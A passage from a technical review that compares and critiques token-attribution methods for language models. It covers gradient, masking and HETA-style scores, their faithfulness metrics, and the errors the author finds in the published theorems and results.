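|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
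| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Soft-NS closely tracks the number of tokens, and random scores rank second on it. The evidence of bias is weaker for Soft-NC, where random scores remove the most tokens but do no better than most other methods.

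### Keeping the same number of words

The corrected metrics, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, make every method keep the same expected share π of the tokens. One raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that

(1/m) · Σ over i of sᵢ^α = π

and then computes the metric with the new scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 already average 0.5. Their squares, 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, average only 0.36, but α = ½ turns them back into the original scores, so both versions now get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat this for π from 0.05 to 0.95, average 15 random maskings at each value, and report the area under the curve.

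The correction leaves two problems. A score of exactly zero stays at zero for any positive α, so a method that gives half the tokens a zero can't reach a π above 0.5. And although the choice of tokens is soft, the masking still replaces whole embeddings with zeros, so each perturbed prompt is as unnatural as in an ordinary deletion test.

On the IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the correction moved random scores from second place to last in the Soft-NS ranking, and moved attention weights and Value Zeroing from the bottom two places to the top two. With Mistral-7B, the corrected ranking also had those two methods at the top and random scores at the bottom.

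### Grad-ELLM

Grad-ELLM combines gradients with attention. At each layer it takes the attention output at the last position, computes the gradient of the target's logit with respect to that output, and scores token i as

scoreᵢ = ReLU(Σ over c of w_c · λᵢ · v_ic)

Here w_c is the gradient for coordinate c, v_ic is coordinate c of token i's value vector, and λᵢ is the weight on token i. If λᵢ were the real attention weight, the sum would be a gradient estimate of what the token contributes through its value, with the attention weights held constant. Grad-ELLM instead sets λᵢ by rescaling the query–key products to run from 0 to 1, which avoids the sharp peaks of softmax and spreads the scores over more tokens. ReLU discards negative contributions, and the method then sums the scores from several layers.

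Huang and Chan tested the method on two sets of film reviews (IMDb and SST2), yes/no questions about passages (BoolQ), and two text-generation datasets. It had the best average π-Soft-NC on both models, 0.919 against 0.887 for DeepLIFT on one and 0.520 against 0.517 on the other. No method was consistently best on π-Soft-NS.

These averages are weak evidence for Grad-ELLM. Soft-NC scores can exceed 1, because a partly masked prompt can shift the prediction further than an empty one. In the experiment with the larger gap, Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 on BoolQ and less than 0.8 on every other dataset. Without BoolQ, its average is 0.550, below Value Zeroing (0.568), attention weights (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552). On the other model, the four best methods without BoolQ are within 0.005 of each other, and one of them is random scoring. Huang and Chan also chose the best-performing number of layers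 for each dataset and model, while most of the competing methods ran with default settings.

Random scores did well on π-Soft-NC, which is a reason to be cautious about the metric. On Llama-3.1-70B, they averaged 0.377, ahead of DeepLIFT, gradient × input and integrated gradients. On π-Soft-NS, random scores came last on average on all three models, so that metric is better at separating informative scores from noise. But on SST2, most methods beat random scores on π-Soft-NS only when π was between about 0.5 and 0.65.

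Zeroing a token also changes where the model attends. In a variant that reuses the attention weights from the intact prompt, a gradient-type method had the best average π-Soft-NS on each of the two models, DeepLIFT on one and the plain gradient on the other. With the weights fixed, a token affects the output only through its value, a path that saturation does not affect.

### Masking scores in masking tests

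In the three-sentence example, leave-one-out scores had to come first on the top-1 drop, because they are the drops that the test measures. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore call leave-one-out an oracle for this test. Huang and Chan say that Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound on deletion tests that measure changes in probability. This bound is guaranteed only for the first removal. In the example, the leave-one-out ranking reaches a comprehensiveness of 0.533 out of a possible 0.567, because it misses the redundant pair.

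ContextCite has a similar advantage on the LDS. It fits its weights to the effects of random ablations, and the LDS then tests those weights on more random ablations. This is a fair test of prediction, but it favors ContextCite over methods that don't use randomly ablated inputs.

An attribution method can optimise a faithfulness test directly. The beam search in *Normalized AOPC*, for example, looks for the ranking with the highest comprehensiveness. This doesn't make it the best attribution method, because faithfulness involves more than high comprehensiveness.

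Masking scores and masking tests also use the same kinds of unnatural input. Suppose zeroing a full stop makes a model behave erratically. Leave-one-out gives the full stop a high score, and a deletion test that also uses zeros then confirms that score. A gradient taken at the intact prompt can't capture the disruption, so it does worse on the test, even if the full stop played little part in the original prediction. Using different kinds of mask for scoring and testing removes some of leave-one-out's advantage.

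*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) provides a rare test of faithfulness metrics for chain-of-thought reasoning. It predicted which of two models would look more faithful, then compared them on each metric. Every metric distinguished the models, and the gradient-based metrics ranked them as predicted, but a KL measure of how necessary the reasoning was, computed by blocking attention, reversed the order. One pair of models is little evidence, but the result shows that intervening on a model doesn't guarantee a valid metric.

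### Gradients and masking on the same data

Masking methods don't win every deletion test, so circularity can't be the only thing that determines the results. Huang and Chan also ran deletion and insertion tests, removing or adding 5% of the tokens at a time and recording how often the model's answer differed from its original one. Higher values are better for deletion, and lower values are better for insertion. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

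| Dataset and test | Value Zeroing | Gradient × input | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, deletion | 0.262 | 0.193 | 0.177 |
| SST2, deletion | 0.346 | 0.306 | 0.287 |
| BoolQ, deletion | 0.249 | 0.296 | 0.229 |
| IMDb, insertion | 0.083 | 0.129 | 0.172 |
| SST2, insertion | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.258 |
| BoolQ, insertion | 0.190 | 0.101 | 0.209 |

Masking did better on film reviews and gradients did better on questions about a passage. This held in both tests, and with Mistral-7B as well. With Llama on IMDb, integrated gradients and plain gradients did worse than a random ranking in the deletion test. Masking did better on reviews but needed about seventy times as much computation, with Value Zeroing taking 45 seconds per review and gradient × input taking 0.6 seconds.

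*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* covers more models but far fewer prompts. It compares its own score with gradient × input, gradient SHAP (gradients averaged between the input and baselines), LIME (a linear model fitted to masked inputs), occlusion, and ReAgent (which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives). The six models range from GPT-2 with 137 million parameters to Qwen3 with 1.7 billion.

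The paper uses four metrics: comprehensiveness, sufficiency, NAOPC and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change after a random perturbation, so it is a squared version of the faithfulness error from the first section. The paper's own score was best or close to best in most cases, and neither gradients nor masking was better overall. With only seven prompts, small differences mean little. ReAgent didn't run on the Llama model.

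The proposed score avoids artificial masks by averaging the response's probability over every vocabulary token that could fill the masked position, weighting each token by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. This keeps the inputs more natural but requires a model run for every possible replacement. The deletion test in that paper may be biased towards scores built from replacements, because it also replaces tokens instead of removing them.

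### Retraining the model

RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), described in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), handles unnatural inputs by training a new model on them. It ranks the inputs in every training example, removes the top fraction, and retrains on what remains. If the new model's accuracy falls sharply, the removed inputs carried information that the remaining ones did not supply. On artificial data, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed, when the informative ones began to disappear.

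The method needs a new model for every attribution method and removal level, and the original paper trained five each time to average out random variation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three repetitions, which required 120 training runs. It used small images because training on a full-size image dataset would have taken too long. For a language model with billions of parameters, 120 pretraining runs are impractical. Training one model with random masks, as Madsen and colleagues did, provides part of the benefit in a single run.

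*GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR measures a series of new models, so its results reflect which features matter in the dataset more than how the original model reached its answers. If two inputs carry the same information, the new model learns to use whichever remains, and accuracy may not fall until both are removed.

The retrained model can even learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to how blurry the attribution maps are. In an experiment from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR results level with those of the leading methods, though smoothing adds no information about the model.

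### Facts planted in long prompts

Another way to avoid circularity is to build a prompt for which the right answer is known. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a made-up password in a long stretch of unrelated text and asked the model for it. After checking that the model answered correctly, they computed

Hit Ratio = (total score on the system prompt, password sentence and question) / (total score on all tokens)

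They compared two gradient methods with several others. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by removing tokens, AtMan suppresses attention to tokens and measures the effect on the output, and AT2 fits a linear model to attention weights. Their own method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), adds a number αᵢ to every attention score that points at token i, in all heads and layers. It then adjusts these numbers to minimise

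−log p(target) + λ · Σ over i of σ(αᵢ)

The first term raises the target's probability, and the second keeps most of the biases low. ABO uses gradients to search for an effective intervention and uses the learned biases as the scores, instead of taking scores directly from the gradients. The table gives Hit Ratios in percent.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, 1K tokens | Llama-2-7B, 4K tokens | Mistral-7B, 1K tokens | Mistral-7B, 10K tokens |
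|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.50 | 1.88 | 7.20 | 0.72 |
| Gradient norm | 11.49 | 2.28 | 10.22 | 1.17 |
| Gradient × input | 12.20 | 1.68 | 13.58 | 1.81 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.73 | 5.24 | 15.54 | 3.73 |
| AtMan | 19.94 | 4.34 | 20.22 | 3.12 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 6.62 | 20.43 | 5.59 |
| ABO | 41.75 | 18.83 | 45.34 | 15.43 |

Masking-based methods did better than gradients at every length shown, and ABO did best. The comparison with equal scores suggests a milder problem in long prompts than the collapse of existing methods that Zhang and colleagues conclude. On Mistral-7B, AT2's share fell from 20% to 6% as the prompt grew tenfold, but the relevant tokens' share of the text also fell tenfold. AT2 therefore improved from 2.8 to 7.8 times the share that equal scores would give, and AtMan improved from 2.8 to 4.3 times. A method's share can fall even when the important tokens score far above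 average, because thousands of small errors on irrelevant tokens add up. The exception is gradient × input on Llama-2, which did worse than equal scores at 4,000 tokens.

The Hit Ratio has two other weaknesses. It counts the whole system prompt as relevant, including the first tokens, which often act as attention sinks. It also rewards concentrated scores, which ABO's penalty term encourages. A method can do much better on a rank-based test, as ContextCite did when tested on finding planted instructions.

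Their pruning experiment avoids both weaknesses. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured accuracy. With half the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B's accuracy was about 79% for both gradient methods, 81% for AtMan and AT2, and 82% for ABO. With 95% removed, it was 10% for the gradient methods, 34% for AtMan, 36% for AT2 and 51% for ABO. The gradient methods could identify clearly useless text but were poor at finding the few tokens the answer needed.

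### Circuits and measured effects

For components inside a model, the natural test is the rank correlation between a method's scores and the exact effects of activation patching. It ignores the size of the estimates and tests components one at a time, so it can't detect interactions. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, on which GIM did well, patches many components together instead. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

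F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference between the logits of the original prompt's answer and an altered prompt's answer, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component patched. Let C_k be the circuit that keeps a fraction k of the connections. The benchmark's two measures are

CPR = ∫₀¹ F(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − F(C_k)| dk

These are the two measures reported earlier for GIM: the circuit performance ratio (CPR), where high values are good, and the circuit–model distance (CMD), where 0 is best. The benchmark estimates both from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. Under the published formula, circuits with at least a tenth of the connections account for about 93% of the weight, so the measures barely reflect whether a method can find a very small circuit.

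Mueller and colleagues trained one model in the benchmark to use a particular circuit, so the correct answer is known. The table shows each method's AUROC for separating that circuit's connections from the rest (0.5 is chance), along with CMD for two ordinary models on the task of naming the recipient of an object.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | GPT-2 Small, CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
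| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Plain gradients (EAP) | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching did best on GPT-2 and worst on the other two. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because exact patching is slow, and that the effects of patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of patching them together. An AUROC of 0.28 is well below chance, so the true connections tended to rank below the others. Noise from a small sample would push the result towards 0.5, so something more systematic probably went wrong.

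Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across the benchmark, but plain gradients did better on the hardest science questions with Llama-3.1 8B. There, plain gradients had a CMD of 0.18, compared with 0.22 for integrated gradients over inputs and 0.37 for integrated gradients over activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later used RelP's modified gradients in the benchmark's best methods and found that they also worked well on Llama 3.1.

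Agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that their scores are faithful. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored 116 sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input. When the classifier being explained was a small neural network, the methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of each feature's measured effect at only 0.20 to 0.28. None of the methods reliably predicted the effect's direction. Methods also often disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

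Part of that gap may arise because the scores explained a sentiment classifier that Xie and Al-Moubayed had trained on the features, while the interventions measured the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". A score could be faithful to the classifier without predicting what the language model does.

They also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. The scores identified the affected features with an AUROC of 0.79 when the edit added a clause with a clear sentiment, but only 0.52, barely above chance, when it deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. This is probably because these methods multiply a feature's sensitivity by how far its activation is from a baseline. A feature that the deletion has switched off is often already close to the baseline, so it gets a score near zero.

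## HETA: combining attention flow, curvature and divergence

Gradients can be close to zero for a token that matters, and masking one token at a time can miss effects that several tokens have together. Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA), which Pramanik and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tries to overcome both limits by combining three measurements. Its score for token i is

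scoreᵢ = Mᵢ · (β · Sᵢ + γ · Iᵢ)

M measures the attention flow from the token to the position that predicts the target. S measures the curvature of the log-probability g around the token's embedding, and I is the KL divergence that results from masking the token. The weights β and γ are both ½ in the main experiments. None of the parts can be negative, so a token that makes the target less likely gets a positive score, just like one that makes it more likely.

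### The three parts of the score

M starts from attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights along each route from a token to the target's position and adds the products. Suppose the last position attends to token A directly with weight 0.1 and to token B with weight 0.4, and B attends to A with weight 0.5 in the previous layer. The two routes contribute 0.1 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so A's total is 0.3.

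Attention to a token has little effect if the head copies almost nothing from it. HETA therefore multiplies each rollout weight Φᵢ by the size of what the head would copy:

Mᵢ = (1/Z) · Σ over layers and heads of Φᵢ · ‖vᵢW_O‖₁

Here vᵢ is the token's value vector in that head, W_O is the head's output matrix, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing by Z makes the values of M sum to one over the prompt. Pramanik and colleagues call M a gate because it multiplies the rest of the score.

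To get S, HETA draws a vector r of random +1s and −1s, with one entry for each coordinate of token i's embedding. It multiplies the Hessian by this vector, keeps the part of the result that belongs to token i, and adds up the absolute values. It then averages over m draws:

Sᵢ ≈ (1/m) · Σ over k = 1 … m of ‖Hᵢᵢrₖ‖₁

Hᵢᵢ is the d × d block of the Hessian that contains the second derivatives with respect to token i's own coordinates. Each draw takes one Hessian-vector product. (HETA can also use the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of H, but then S largely measures a local version of the KL term.)

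The term I is the ordinary divergence score D(P‖Q), which requires one extra run of the model for each token. If the answer has several tokens, HETA computes a score for each answer token and adds the scores.

To reduce computation, HETA replaces the Hessian with a rank-64 approximation, which keeps only the Hessian's 64 strongest directions, and splits long prompts into 512-token windows that overlap by half. For Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested, it also computes curvature only in the last six layers.

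The published algorithm rescales the gate M to sum to one within each window, so a window of irrelevant text gets the same total as the window that contains the evidence. A token's gate value therefore depends on how it compares with the other tokens in its window, not with the rest of the prompt.

### The argument for combining them

Each part can make up for a weakness in another. Attention rollout shows where information could flow but not whether it changed the prediction, which the KL term measures. The masking used for the KL term damages the text, and the attention gate can lower the score of a token that matters mainly because removing it disrupts the input. Curvature can detect a token when the gradient of g with respect to it is zero but the second derivative is not. In the earlier example (x₁ − x₂)², where gradients and integrated gradients score both inputs at zero, the second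 derivative with respect to each input is 2.

M multiplies the other terms so that a token with no route to the target scores zero. S and I are added so that, when a route exists, either strong curvature or a large divergence is enough for a high score.

Pramanik and colleagues also prove a useful guarantee. Let δᵢ be the total absolute change in the next-token probabilities when one masks token i. By Pinsker's inequality,

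scoreᵢ ≥ ½ · γ · Mᵢ · δᵢ²

If masking a token moves 20 percentage points of probability from one output to another, δᵢ is 0.4 and the KL divergence is at least 0.08. HETA therefore gives a nonzero score to any token whose masking changes the prediction, unless M is zero. A gradient can be zero for such a token. KL alone also guarantees a nonzero score, even when M is zero.

Softmax gives every earlier position some positive weight, so M is never exactly zero for a token in the prompt. Another theorem in the paper, that a token with M = 0 gets a score of zero, is therefore true but excludes only later tokens, which the model can't read anyway.

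### Scores that don't add up to the drop

HETA's theory uses the faithfulness error from the first section to evaluate attribution scores. This error is the gap between the drop from masking a set of tokens and the sum of their scores. The gate makes it large. The values of M sum to one, so the total of all the scores is a weighted average of the tokens' values of βS + γI and can't exceed the largest of them, however many tokens contribute to the prediction.

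Let each sentence in the two-sentence prompt be one input between 0 and 1, and let the gate give each sentence a weight of ½. The curvature S is 0.0044 and the KL divergence I is 0.048, so each sentence scores ½ × (0.0022 + 0.0239) = 0.013.

| Masked | Log-probability drop | Sum of KL scores | Sum of HETA scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.013 |
| Both sentences | 3.048 | 0.095 | 0.026 |

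HETA is less accurate than KL alone on both tests. The redundancy that makes the KL scores too low also makes the curvature tiny, since the model is saturated when both sentences are present.

Pramanik and colleagues argue that HETA's scores sum to roughly the total drop in g when interactions between tokens are weak, but the gate prevents this even when there are no interactions. Suppose each of 100 tokens independently lowers g by 0.03, with a KL divergence of about the same size. Masking all of them lowers g by 3, but the KL part of HETA's total is only 0.015. Scores used only to rank tokens don't need to add up.

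The curvature term, S, also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Suppose a model stores its embeddings at half their length and doubles them before the first layer. Its predictions are unchanged, and so is every log-probability drop and KL divergence. But the second derivatives with respect to the stored embeddings, and therefore S, are four times as large, which can change the ranking of tokens. Multiplying the curvature by the actual masking step, as the second-order corrections in an earlier section do, would cancel the change in scale. HETA's S doesn't include the step, so fixed weights of ½ and ½ give the curvature term a different influence in each model.

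### The error bound fails

Theorem A2.2 is the main theoretical claim for HETA. It states that the faithfulness error on a masked set R is at most

min{ ½‖H‖·‖ΔX‖², ½‖H_off‖·‖ΔX‖² + Σεᵢ } − βc·Σ‖Δxᵢ‖·‖Hᵢᵢ‖ − γc′·Σ max(0, dropᵢ) + C‖ΔX‖³

The first expression in the braces is Lemma A2.1's upper bound on the error of a gradient estimate. The second is meant to bound the error of the summed KL scores. H_off contains the parts of the Hessian that link different tokens, and εᵢ is the gap between token i's KL divergence and its own drop. The sums run over the masked tokens, c and c′ are positive constants, and the last term covers third-order effects. According to the theorem, HETA takes the better of the two bounds and subtracts something from it.

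The subtraction can make the bound negative, which is impossible for an absolute error. As the change ΔX gets smaller, the first expression in the braces shrinks with the square of its length, while the subtracted curvature term shrinks only in proportion to its length. For a single masked token with ‖H‖ = ‖Hᵢᵢ‖ = 1, β = ½, c = 1 and a change of length 0.1, the gradient bound is 0.005 and the subtracted term is 0.05. The bound on the error is then −0.045 plus a third-order term of 0.001 times C, and subtracting the drop lowers it further. Whenever β and some token's own curvature are positive, the bound becomes negative for small enough changes. With a smaller c, this happens at a shorter length.

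The theorem's assumptions break down for small changes, because they require S to be roughly proportional to the length of the masking step, and S is computed at the real input without reference to any mask. Ruling out small changes would not save the theorem, because its conclusion is that HETA beats both other methods "for sufficiently small" changes.

The proof wrongly subtracts HETA's scores from bounds on the errors of other methods. HETA doesn't contain the gradient estimate, so a bound on that estimate's error doesn't limit HETA's error. Even if a method did add a positive correction to an existing estimate, the error would fall only if the estimate had been too low, and would grow if it had been too high.

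As the masking step gets shorter, a token's KL divergence shrinks faster than its drop. The gap εᵢ therefore becomes almost as large as the drop itself, and the KL bound becomes very weak, unless the drop is zero to first order.

### Curvature in the wrong place

The estimator of S uses only Hᵢᵢ, the curvature within one token, which masking that token alone already captures. Like the KL scores, it leaves out the interaction between tokens. The theorem's failure would matter less if S measured this interaction.

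The appendix gives a different definition, in which S is the sum of the absolute values of all the Hessian entries in token i's rows, including those that link it to other tokens. The two versions disagree on the simplest interactions:

| Function at a = b = 1 | Single drops | Joint drop | S as estimated | S as defined | Change needed in each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab (needs both) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −½ |
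| a + b − ab (needs either) | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +½ |

The last column gives the change that would make two equal scores add up to the joint drop. The estimator doesn't detect either interaction. The broader definition detects both but doesn't distinguish them, because it takes absolute values. Adding its value to the scores moves them in the right direction for the redundant inputs but the wrong direction for the inputs needed together.

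The estimator also underestimates the defined value within a single token, because random signs make the entries of a row partly cancel before HETA takes the absolute value. For a row of 4,096 equal entries, the definition gives 4,096 times one entry, but the estimator averages about 51 times one entry. More draws reduce the noise in the estimate but do not reduce this bias.

HETA has no first-order term either. If g changes at a constant rate as a token's embedding moves, S is zero, however steep the change is. The KL term still captures the size of the token's effect, but not its direction. So HETA with the exact Hessian is a gated KL score plus a measure of curvature, with no gradient estimate of the drop, although its theory compares it with gradient methods.

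### What the least-squares result proves

Pramanik and colleagues also argue that their formula is not an arbitrary mixture. They consider fitting the scores by least squares to the drops from many masked sets R, with the scores restricted to the form M(βS + γI). Theorem A2.5 states that the best β and γ for this problem give the best scores of that form.

The theorem is correct, but it follows from the definition of "best". It would hold even if S and I were irrelevant quantities, such as a word's length and its position in the alphabet, so it doesn't show that any scores of this form are accurate. Adding a gradient estimate as a third quantity could not increase the minimum error, so the theorem gives no reason to leave gradients out.

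The main experiments use β = γ = ½, which did best among five settings whose weights sum to one, rather than the fitted weights that the theorem describes. For the two-sentence prompt, a least-squares fit that counts the three possible sets equally would raise both weights to about 40. Each sentence would then score 1.03, the compromise from the first section, which still misses every set by 0.98.

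The five settings provide some evidence for combining KL and curvature. A faithfulness loss, where lower is better, was 0.179 with KL alone, 0.254 with curvature alone and 0.108 with equal weights on the two.

A separate theorem bounds the error from the low-rank and windowed approximations. The bound is the sum of the attention lost at window edges, the discarded part of the Hessian and the change in the predictions when the model is given less text. The idea is sound, but the constants are wrong or unusable. The proof uses a factor of √d to convert between two measures of a matrix's size, but the correct factor for a prompt of T tokens is d√T, which is about 1,450 times larger when d = 4,096 and T = 512. The bound also multiplies the change in predictions by 1/μ, where μ is the lowest probability allowed for any vocabulary token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 1/μ is at least 50,000,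 so even tiny changes make the bound very large.

### Results on Soft-NC and Soft-NS

A method can work well without a valid theory, so the experiments matter more. Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on GPT-J 6B, Phi-3-Medium (14 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-3B, using three public datasets:

- LongRA places distracting sentences between related words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo".
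- TellMeWhy asks why a character in a short story did something.
- WikiBio asks the model to continue a biography.

HETA was compared with nine other methods. The table shows Soft-NC scores on LongRA (higher is better) for HETA and three of those methods. Peering matches the hidden states of answer tokens to those of the prompt.

| Model | HETA | Integrated gradients | Peering | ReAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
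| GPT-J 6B | 10.3 | 1.87 | 2.05 | 1.68 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 10.8 | 1.95 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.1 | 1.20 | 2.05 | 1.66 |

HETA also had the highest Soft-NC and Soft-NS scores on the other datasets. Its lead was smallest on WikiBio, where its Soft-NC score with GPT-J was 3.80, compared with 1.91 for attention rollout, the second-best method.

These numbers are hard to interpret. Under the formulas in the previous section, Soft-NC can't be negative and Soft-NS must lie between 0 and 1. The HETA results include a Soft-NC of −1.48 and a Soft-NS of 2.60, so they must use another scale, which the paper doesn't define. On a scale that allows negative values, a score five times as high doesn't necessarily mean five times the effect. Huang and Chan later pointed out that these metrics can depend on a method's average score as well as on which tokens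 it selects.

The published scores appear to contain a copying error. Four of the baselines, including ReAgent, have exactly the same scores on Phi-3-Medium as on Qwen2.5-3B for both metrics and all three datasets. These 24 matches are between models of very different sizes from different companies, so at least one set of these baseline results is probably wrong.

The text also says that ReAgent "consistently ranks second". On LongRA with GPT-J, both Peering and integrated gradients beat it on Soft-NC, and it came sixth on TellMeWhy. It was second on Soft-NC only with Llama. An earlier workshop paper by Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, makes the same statement about the same GPT-J scores and calls the method HEAT.

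### Finding the relevant half of a paragraph

For another test, Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 paragraphs, each joining part of a story summary to a passage that answers a science question. In their example, a woman returns to her village after a storm, and the text then explains that photosynthesis happens mainly in leaves. The model is asked where photosynthesis happens, and the methods must explain the first token of its answer.

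The labels are the words that both GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked as needed to answer each question. Two people checked 200 of the paragraphs. They judged about 93% of the labelled tokens correct, and the labels covered about 88% of the tokens they would have marked themselves. The labels are reasonably good, but like the sentence labels used to evaluate ARC-JSD, they identify text that supports the answer, which is not necessarily the text that the model used.

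The test's measure is Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA). After rescaling the scores so that they sum to one over the paragraph, one computes

DSA = (total score on the labelled tokens in the science passage) − (total score on the story)

DSA must lie between −1 and 1 for scores that can't be negative, such as HETA's, but the reported values for HETA run from 4.25 on Phi-3 to 5.10 on Llama. They might be percentages, though this isn't stated in the paper. In that case, 5.10 would mean that the labelled words received only about five percentage points more of the total score than the story did. On the same scale, ReAgent scored 3.35 to 3.78, while integrated gradients, ContextCite and attention rollout scored below zero on every model.

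The construction also favours methods that give high scores to recent tokens. The story always comes before the science passage, so a method can avoid the penalty for scoring the story by preferring text near the end. Swapping the order in half the paragraphs would show how much of HETA's advantage depends on position.

### Removing one part at a time

Ablations test whether HETA needs all three of its parts. The table's Soft-NC and DSA results come from GPT-J, and its last two columns come from a stress test on Phi-3-Medium. "Voice" is the rank correlation between a sentence's scores before and after switching it between active and passive voice. F1 measures how well the top-scoring tokens match the labels.

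| Version | Soft-NC | DSA | Voice | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 9.78 | 4.70 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gate only | 3.12 | 2.21 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Curvature only | 2.89 | 2.97 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| KL only | 2.23 | 2.74 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Curvature and KL, no gate | 4.31 | 1.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Curvature and KL, equal gate | 3.89 | 1.54 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

Taken at face value, the combination works far better than any part alone. But several of these numbers conflict with each other or with the main results:

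- The full method's Soft-NC of 9.78 is supposed to be an average over all datasets. Its GPT-J scores on the three public datasets average only 7.77. Including the curated paragraphs could raise the average to 9.78 only if HETA scored 15.8 on them, far above its other results.
- An equal gate multiplies every token's score by the same number, which can't change their order. The last two rows should therefore have the same rank correlation and the same F1, apart from random variation in S. They differ by 0.07 and 0.05, when the stated standard deviation is below 0.04.
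- The "KL only" and "curvature only" results for voice and F1 are identical to those for β = 0 and γ = 0 in the experiment on weights. That experiment used the formula with the gate, while these versions are supposed to have no gate.
- On any one paragraph, the DSA of curvature and KL together must lie between their separate values, if one always counts the same labelled tokens. The combined average of 1.68 is well below both 2.97 and 2.74, which is possible only if the worse of the two parts usually dominated.

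The table also has no gradient version, so it can't show whether curvature is better than a first-order score in the same formula. The closest comparison is an experiment on computation, where replacing S with the squared gradient lowered the deletion score (AOPC) from 0.61 to 0.52 and F1 from 0.89 to 0.81. That is some evidence for curvature, but the squared gradient discards the gradient's sign and doesn't account for the masking step. A fairer comparison would combine the gate with gradient × input or with the signed log-probability drop.

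Another experiment removed one part of HETA at a time and averaged the results over all four models. It masked the 60% of tokens with the lowest scores before the model checked a factual claim, then measured the change in exact-match accuracy. Accuracy rose by 3.7 with full HETA, 2.5 without curvature, 2.0 without KL and 1.6 without the gate, compared with 0.9 for integrated gradients and 2.0 for ReAgent. Removing curvature also did the least damage on the experiment's other five measures. A gated KL score without second derivatives would still have beaten every baseline on the fact-checking test.

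### Patching and deletion

Patching gives more direct evidence. On 2,000 examples, Pramanik and colleagues replaced a token's contribution to the target's position with its contribution from a reference run. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's ranking of the tokens and the resulting drops in the target's log-probability.

| Method | GPT-J 6B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.78 | 0.75 |
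| HETA without the gate | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Attention rollout | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Token gradients | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Causal tracing | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Patching HETA's five highest-ranked tokens lowered GPT-J's log-probability for the target by an average of 0.143, making the target about 13% less likely. With token gradients, the average drop was 0.067, making it about 6% less likely.

These results favour HETA over gradients more clearly than any others in the paper, with two qualifications. First, the intervention changes what flows into the target's position, which is close to what the gate measures, so it may favour methods with a gate. Plain attention rollout did poorly, however, so tracing attention is not enough to do well. Second, causal tracing ranks tokens by the effects of interventions, so its ranking would have matched the test perfectly if it had used the same intervention. Its correlation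 was 0.62, so the interventions differed, and the result depends on which one is taken as the standard. Pramanik and colleagues instead attribute causal tracing's lower score to its lack of curvature and KL terms.

Against the objection that the gate follows only attention, the HETA paper argues that it implicitly includes the effects of feed-forward layers because it combines rollout with Hessian sensitivity. But the formula for M contains no Hessian. The full score includes these effects through S and I, but a token with a small M still gets a low score if its influence passes mainly through routes that rollout underestimates.

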